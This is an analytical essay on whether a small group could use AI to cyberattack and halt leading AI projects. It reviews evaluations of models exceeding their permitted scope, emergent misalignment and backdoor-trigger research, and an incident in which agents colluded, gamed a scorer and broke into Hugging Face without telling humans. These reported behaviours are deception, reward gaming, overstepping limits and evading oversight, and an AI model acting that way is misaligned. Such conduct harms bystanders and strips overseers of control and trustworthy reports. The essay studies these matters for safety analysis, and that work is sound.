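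AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in 2026. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as a model from the previous November. The institute therefore estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a short task, but safeguards hardly hindered the testing. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far.

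The gap gives defenders a head start. If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months means the best open-weight model can do tasks roughly a third to a half as long as the best closed model can. AISI warns that open-weight models may not repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made, but Haigh, who puts the lag at four to six months, expects them to match Astra's cyber ability during 2027.

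When that happens, a small group will be able to get the help it needs without anyone's permission, as will every criminal gang and every other group that believes it has found a way to save the world.

### How secure AI developers are

A pivotal act would have to succeed against AI developers, and outsiders know little about how secure those developers are because companies rarely publish details that would help an attacker. Public information suggests that ordinary attackers can sometimes get in, and that developers don't claim they can keep out a determined state.

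*The New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details of employees' discussions, but didn't reach the systems where the company builds its AI. When Anthropic adopted stricter protections for its most capable models in May 2025, it said they were meant to stop most attackers from stealing the weights, but it didn't promise they would stop a state that specifically targeted the company.

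The most striking evidence is the Hugging Face break-in, which shows that AI can break into a real AI company without human help. Booz Allen emphasises that OpenAI's agents discovered new flaws on their own. But Hugging Face mainly hosts other people's models and data, so its network may be quite unlike the one where a leading laboratory trains its next model. Hugging Face also noticed the attack and disclosed it within days, so a group that needed to reach ten companies before any of them raised the alarm would have had very little time.

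Security at the labs has probably improved since then, but outsiders can't easily tell by how much. Anthropic dealt with thousands of flaws in late 2026, which could mean that the company is now very secure, or that it had been careless before and still has many left.

### From one network to a lasting stop

In Zero Energy, a model succeeded as soon as it had administrative control of the research network. Someone attempting a pivotal act would still have most of the work to do. They would have to use that control to cause damage that the owner couldn't undo from backups, and do the same at every leading project. None of AISI's ranges measures how long a victim takes to recover, because nobody in them tries to restore the damaged systems.

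Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. At $168 a run, attacking a hundred networks like Zero Energy would cost about $17,000. The harder problems are getting in from outside, staying hidden from security staff, causing lasting damage, and reaching every project that matters. Suppose a group had a 95% chance of succeeding at each of four steps: getting in, taking control, avoiding detection and doing lasting damage. It would have an 81% chance of success against one project, but only a 13% chance against all of ten projects if their defences were independent.

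AI may not reduce all these obstacles equally. The models are quickly getting better at finding a way through a network, and nothing in AISI's results suggests that this will stop. It is unknown whether they can outwit an alert security team, though AISI intends to test them in more realistic conditions. But even a model that passed every test couldn't use hacking to destroy an offline backup or erase engineers' knowledge of how they built their last model.

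So the evidence supports a weaker version of the first step. With the AI of late 2026, a small, skilled group could probably disrupt some organisations that it could not have disrupted two years earlier. No published test or known attack comes close to showing that such a group could stop many well-defended AI projects for years. This may still become possible, given that AISI's own experts expected Zero Energy to last much longer than it did.

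Both Astra models did this well in AISI's tests with their cyber safeguards switched off, and the public can't use them in that form. Access is mostly limited to OpenAI's staff, its approved testers and government evaluators. Anyone else would have to get past the safeguards or wait for an open-weight equivalent. By the time one was released, the laboratories they hoped to stop would have had months to search their own networks for weaknesses with better models.

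## 2025 to 2026: whether weaker AI systems are easier to keep aligned

A group that got hold of an open-weight model would still need it to do what they asked and nothing else. This section examines the claim that this is easier with a weaker AI. "Weaker" could mean less capable, narrower or less autonomous, and these don't always go together. A chess program, for example, is narrow and does nothing until someone makes a move, but it plays better than any human.

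### Less capable models

The most direct comparison is a simulated security test of three OpenAI models, whose results AISI published in September 2026. The models had permission to attack certain systems. AISI counted how often they went beyond those and completed a supply-chain attack, inserting harmful code into software that other people would later install. GPT-6 Astra did this in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Nobody had asked for these attacks, and Astra used fake identities to deceive the simulated developers whose software it targeted.

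AISI deliberately made the test hard. It switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests and, as Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* explains, gave the models a summary of earlier failed attempts, so the permitted routes already looked unpromising. Even when AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. AISI considers the main weakness of its results to be that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation. This could have made it more careful because it suspected a test, or less careful because nothing was real.

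These rates depend on both how often a model tries something forbidden and how often it succeeds. If Astra and Sol both started an attack in 35% of runs, Astra would reach 29.2% by finishing 83% of its attacks, and Sol would reach 6.3% by finishing 18%. In that case, Sol would be worse at hacking than Astra but no better aligned. AISI also found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities more often than the older models. This suggests that ability isn't the whole explanation, although some of those activities take skill too.

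In July, AISI tested models on a simulated network and let them use the real internet, which produced an unplanned comparison between models. AISI found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, spread across 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%).

The agents in that test had instructions on which networks they could attack, and AISI had named several systems as off limits. But the instructions didn't cover what they could do on the open internet. According to OpenAI, AISI thinks this omission may have contributed to the result. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, found the result "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had removed the filters and provided the internet access itself. His objection is a good reason not to expect such high rates in ordinary use, but it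 does less to explain why models in the same test differed so much.

### Better on average, worse when it goes wrong

In its safety overview for the model, OpenAI says that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. This seems to contradict AISI's finding, but both can be true because a model can improve on average and still get worse in a particular situation. OpenAI's tests averaged over many kinds of situation, while AISI recreated one in which earlier models had already misbehaved.

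There are also reasons to be cautious about the good average. A few days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that not observing failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, points out that Astra is remarkably good at recognising evaluations, so it may behave better in them than elsewhere.

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model its best-aligned so far by nearly every measure it had, but thought the model probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. Anthropic compared it to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but may put clients in greater danger because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs.

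Suppose an old model acts outside its permitted limits once in 1,000 tasks and causes $1,000 of damage each time. A new one does so once in 10,000 tasks, but causes $100,000 of damage. The old model costs its users an average of $1 per task and the new one $10, even though the new one misbehaves a tenth as often. People will probably also give the new model more tasks, with less supervision, because it seems dependable.

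This supports the claim in one respect, because a less capable model does less damage when it disobeys, but it doesn't show that such a model disobeys less often. On OpenAI's figures, Sol disobeys more often than Astra in general, so a group that relied on Sol would have to expect more frequent but smaller failures. Whether the group could tolerate them depends on the operation. If the plan is secret, one unwanted message to the wrong person could expose it.

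OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Punto Informatico connects the decision to the behaviour AISI had found in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to release the model, so its decision not to is more convincing than its favourable claims about other models. But the decision doesn't prove that GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than its predecessor, because OpenAI may have applied a stricter standard after the summer's incidents. The company had also finished a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in time for AISI's December results, so shelving GPT-6.1 Astra did little to slow the growth of the models' abilities.

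### Narrow training with broad effects

Research in 2025 found that narrow training can change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas, so training a model only for the job a group needs done may not avoid these problems.

Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned finished language models, which means they trained them further on a small set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. All the examples were about programming.

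The researchers then asked the models open-ended questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. On eight such questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some of the misaligned answers said that AI should enslave people, and others gave harmful advice to users who had only said they were bored. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%. They named this effect emergent misalignment. A later version of the work, published in *Nature*, reported rates as high as 50%.

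Their controls help explain the cause. A model trained on secure code didn't change in this way, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes in summarizing the experiment. Neither did a model trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a computer security class. So the insecure code can't have caused the change by itself. In the original examples, the assistant deceives someone who trusts it, and the model seems to have learned to be that kind of assistant in general.

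In another version, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular word appeared in the request. The model gave misaligned answers when the word was present and almost none when it was absent, so anyone who tested it without knowing the word would have concluded that it was fine.

A group that trained its own hacking assistant would ask for attack code openly, which makes its situation more like the security class. But its training examples would also involve harm to outsiders who hadn't agreed to it. Perhaps the closest comparison is another control, a model that Betley and colleagues trained to comply with some harmful requests. That model became much more willing to help with harmful requests, but gave far fewer misaligned answers to the open-ended questions than the model trained on insecure code. This suggests that the group's assistant would be more likely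 to obey anyone than to become hostile to everyone. Only a small share of the control model's training examples were harmful, though, so training on a larger share might have a different effect.

Other researchers have reproduced the main result many times. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares the original versions of four models from two developers with versions trained on insecure code and versions trained on matching secure code. The researchers asked each version the same eight questions 30 times and found that training on insecure code lowered the alignment score of all four models. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists replications in which the training examples were bad medical advice or ways of cheating on tests.

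Narrow extra training can make even a generally weak model behave badly on subjects the training never covered. In their 2025 experiments with bad medical advice, Turner and colleagues found this effect in a model with only half a billion parameters, less than a thousandth as many as the largest open-weight models have.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect of narrow training is broad but varies a good deal from question to question. They could use the model's internal activity before that training to partly predict which questions would get bad answers afterwards, which would help someone choose what to test. OpenAI researchers found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore a damaged model's good behaviour, at least on the questions they tested.

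A more basic objection is that real developers mix many kinds of data when they train models. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* cites Minder and colleagues, who argue that training on narrow data alone is an unrealistic stand-in for full training. This is a fair criticism of using these experiments to predict how OpenAI's next model will behave. The objection is less reassuring about a small group that trains a downloaded model on a few thousand examples of the one thing it wants, since the experiments resemble what that group would do.

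The group could instead train its model on the output of a better one, a common way to make a small model more capable. But this can also pass on unwanted traits. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code and had it produce lists of numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model became misaligned too, although the numbers looked meaningless. This seems to happen mainly when both models started out as the same model, so it wouldn't affect every group that used the method, but inspecting the training data isn't enough to rule it out.

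All these experiments used general language models with narrow extra training. The models retain their knowledge of politics, medicine and human nature, and the training only changes how they use it. A program like AlphaFold can't produce views about who should rule the world, and training it on bad examples wouldn't change that. If someone built a hacking tool that narrow, emergent misalignment wouldn't be a concern. But the recent gains in AI hacking come mostly from general models, which can read documentation, write code and work out what an unfamiliar system is for. A tool without that general knowledge would probably help much less.

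### What the agents did to Hugging Face

Autonomy is harder to study in small experiments because its effects depend on what an AI does over hours or days. The best evidence comes from the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to turn a specific software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Under the instructions, any other method would count as a failure. OpenAI started tens of thousands of these agents, each in its own closed environment, and gave some of them enough computing power to work for days.

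Many of the tasks were impossible because the flaw they contained couldn't be used to reach the flag. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of the tasks. Those tasks make up 22% of the collection but 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

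OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they all got their software from a shared internal service, and some of them worked out how to leave notes for one another there. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and their reasoning, which the models write out as text while they work. The researchers report that about 1,200 agents joined in and sent more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of those agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

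Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the correct flag for any task. OpenAI wasn't checking how they obtained the flag, so they could have submitted it and received full marks. But they had read the published paper about ExploitGym and expected a scorer to run such a check, so they spent days trying to fool it.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, an AI classifier found interest in the scorer in 97 and interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89, so most had both motives. About a fifth also wrote about helping the other agents. Some had deliberately ruined their own chances in experiments that would benefit only the others.

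The agents often recognised that they had no permission to do this. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one refused because it considered the activity malicious, but such refusals were very rare. When the attack began, more than 90% of the agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours joined it. Only a few considered telling a human, and none did.

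OpenAI traced some of this to its own training. In one training task, an agent had to give a post on a practice website a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent took control of the computer running the site and changed the time there, and OpenAI's automated system rewarded it for completing the task. Such behaviour became more common as training went on. OpenAI had taught it unintentionally, by training the model not to give up and accidentally giving it tasks that it could finish only by breaking the rules.

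About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model, and nearly all the others were copies of Sol. OpenAI describes the two models as comparable in scale, but it had trained the research model to be especially persistent and to work with other agents. This suggests that training for autonomy mattered more than size, though the proportions must also depend on how many agents of each kind OpenAI had started. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the message board.

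OpenAI later tested how often a model attacks systems outside its task when it runs with the instructions and software that ordinary customers get. These reduced the rate by a factor of more than 100 in some of the preliminary tests, without any change to the model itself. But with tens of thousands of agents, even a hundredfold reduction could leave a few attempts, and in July a single agent's discovery drew in hundreds of others.

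OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June, for example, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity. The staff on duty traced it to an ExploitGym test and decided they didn't need to stop it. The attack ended on 13 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents a week later.

The incident would not have happened if people had only asked a model one question at a time, because an assistant that can't run programs or reach a network can't break into anything by itself, however persistent it is. To that extent, the incident supports the claim that less autonomous systems are safer. But autonomy also accounts for much of what the agents achieved. They went from a first foothold to control of several groups of Hugging Face's machines in under 13 hours, and Wijk and colleagues think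 that together they reached some goals that no single agent of similar ability could have. A group that used AI without this autonomy would lose much of the speed and labour it needed the AI for.

### An AI that explains and doesn't act

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, has proposed a very capable AI with no goals of its own, called Scientist AI. It would try to understand the world as an ideal scientist might, without trying to change it or please anybody. Bengio, Cohen, Fornasiere and colleagues (2025) described it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, and Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it.

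They distinguish three things that make an agent dangerous: intelligence, goals, and the means to act. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence and do without the other two as far as possible. One part of the system would produce theories that might explain the available data and estimate how likely each theory is. Another part would answer questions by combining the theories:

P(answer) = sum over all theories of P(theory, given the data) × P(answer, given the theory).

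Suppose someone asks whether switching off a certain data centre would cut off a hospital's records. The system assigns an 80% probability to the hospital having its own computers, in which case the risk is 1%. It assigns the other 20% to the hospital depending on the data centre, in which case the risk is 90%. The overall risk is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.9, or about 19%. An AI that relied only on the most likely theory would have estimated the risk at 1%.

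Scientist AI would also treat what people write as evidence about the writers rather than as the truth. If thousands of web pages claim that a product is safe, an ordinary language model learns to repeat the claim. Scientist AI should generate possible explanations for why people might have written it, such as that the manufacturer paid them.

A system like this would suit the claim under study well, since it could be expert in computer security without having any goals. But critics had raised most of the difficulties years earlier in the debate over tool AI. Gwern Branwen's prediction that agents will outcompete tools applies to Scientist AI too, although a group that needs help only once may not care about the competition. Yudkowsky's remark that one line of code could connect a planner to the world also applies. A person could build an agent by repeatedly asking the system which action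 is most likely to achieve some goal and having a program carry out each answer and report the result.

Predictions can also influence what they predict. If a trusted system forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. A system trained to be accurate might learn to choose self-fulfilling forecasts. Its designers could have it predict what would happen if nobody read the forecast, but that forecast may be wrong once somebody reads it.

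Such a system also may not match ordinary models, and in 2025 it was only a research plan. The number of possible theories about anything complicated is enormous, so the system could only approximate the sum above, and its safety would depend on how good the approximation was. It may be particularly poorly suited to hacking. The Astra models beat AISI's hardest test by running one experiment after another and learning from the results. With Scientist AI, a person would have to run every experiment, which might turn hours of work into weeks.

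Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI to supervise other AIs. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action would cause serious harm, and block the action if that chance was too high. An honest system would probably block most attacks on the world's AI companies, because they might harm hospitals and other bystanders.

### How much a person can check

Limited assistance is supposed to be safe because people make the decisions. The investigation at OpenAI shows how difficult it can be for people to do this, even when they are experts who want to be careful. Wijk and colleagues had only six days to review about 1,300 extremely long records of agents' work, so they gave much of the reading to copies of Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

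The investigators chose the questions and wrote the conclusions themselves, so this was limited assistance in the sense used here. But they had to rely on a lot that they couldn't check. One copy of Sol overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of records. A third described an agent's deceptive behaviour without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators found no sign that Sol was lying, but they couldn't rule it out, and Sol was one of the models they were investigating.

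They concluded that they couldn't have done the work in the time without AI, but that a competent person with enough time wouldn't have made most of these mistakes. Someone planning a large cyber operation would face the same choice between speed and understanding, and would probably be in more of a hurry. If they overlooked a detail, the operation could shut down something other than an AI project.

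Requiring the AI to get permission before each important step doesn't necessarily solve this. In AISI's simulation, Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked before attacking anything outside the test, but Astra often did. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and Help Net Security reports that it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply probably wasn't written by a person. A human who read the request and refused it might have stopped the attack, though one who approved everything out of habit would not have. In this respect, the more capable model gave its operators a better chance.

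### An obedient assistant and the person who directs it

Even a perfectly obedient AI can do great harm if the person directing it is malicious or mistaken. OpenAI says in its plans for Astra that it has to guard against both people who misuse the model and unauthorised actions by the model itself. Making an AI more obedient helps only with the second problem.

An obedient AI assistant would make the safety of a pivotal act depend on the judgement of the group attempting it. The members would have to be right about which systems to attack, how much damage the attacks would do and whether the delay would help anyone. They would also have to trust each other and protect the assistant from theft, because an assistant that obeys any member would also obey one with other plans, or a thief who copied it.

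An assistant with some values of its own might catch a few of these mistakes. Even in the Hugging Face incident, ethical objections occasionally made a difference. One agent found a way to send email and asked the others whether it should ask a researcher for access to some data. Another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped it. The objection was minor compared with the break-in itself, but a purely obedient assistant wouldn't have raised it.

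An assistant with values may also object to the group's operation. It might point out that the plan would harm bystanders, or that other people had no say in it. The group would then have to decide whether the AI was misaligned or understood the situation better than they did.

### Models that refuse

Developers already train their models to turn down such requests, and the public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber work. As with safeguards against coups, an exception for well-meaning people would be useless because a criminal or a spy could claim it too. A group that honestly explained its plan to disable every leading AI project would be describing the kind of attack these safeguards are meant to prevent.

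OpenAI considers a model well aligned when it follows the company's rules even if a customer wants something else. The group needs a model that follows the group, so the better OpenAI gets at aligning its models in this sense, the less useful they are to the group.

The remaining option is open-weight models, which refuse less often and which users can train further to remove the refusals. The group would then be using a narrow set of examples to change a general model's behaviour, as Betley and colleagues did, and would have to find out for itself what else had changed. OpenAI has its own safety researchers and monitoring tools, but it recognised the pattern in its research model's training only after the attack, when it went back through millions of records.
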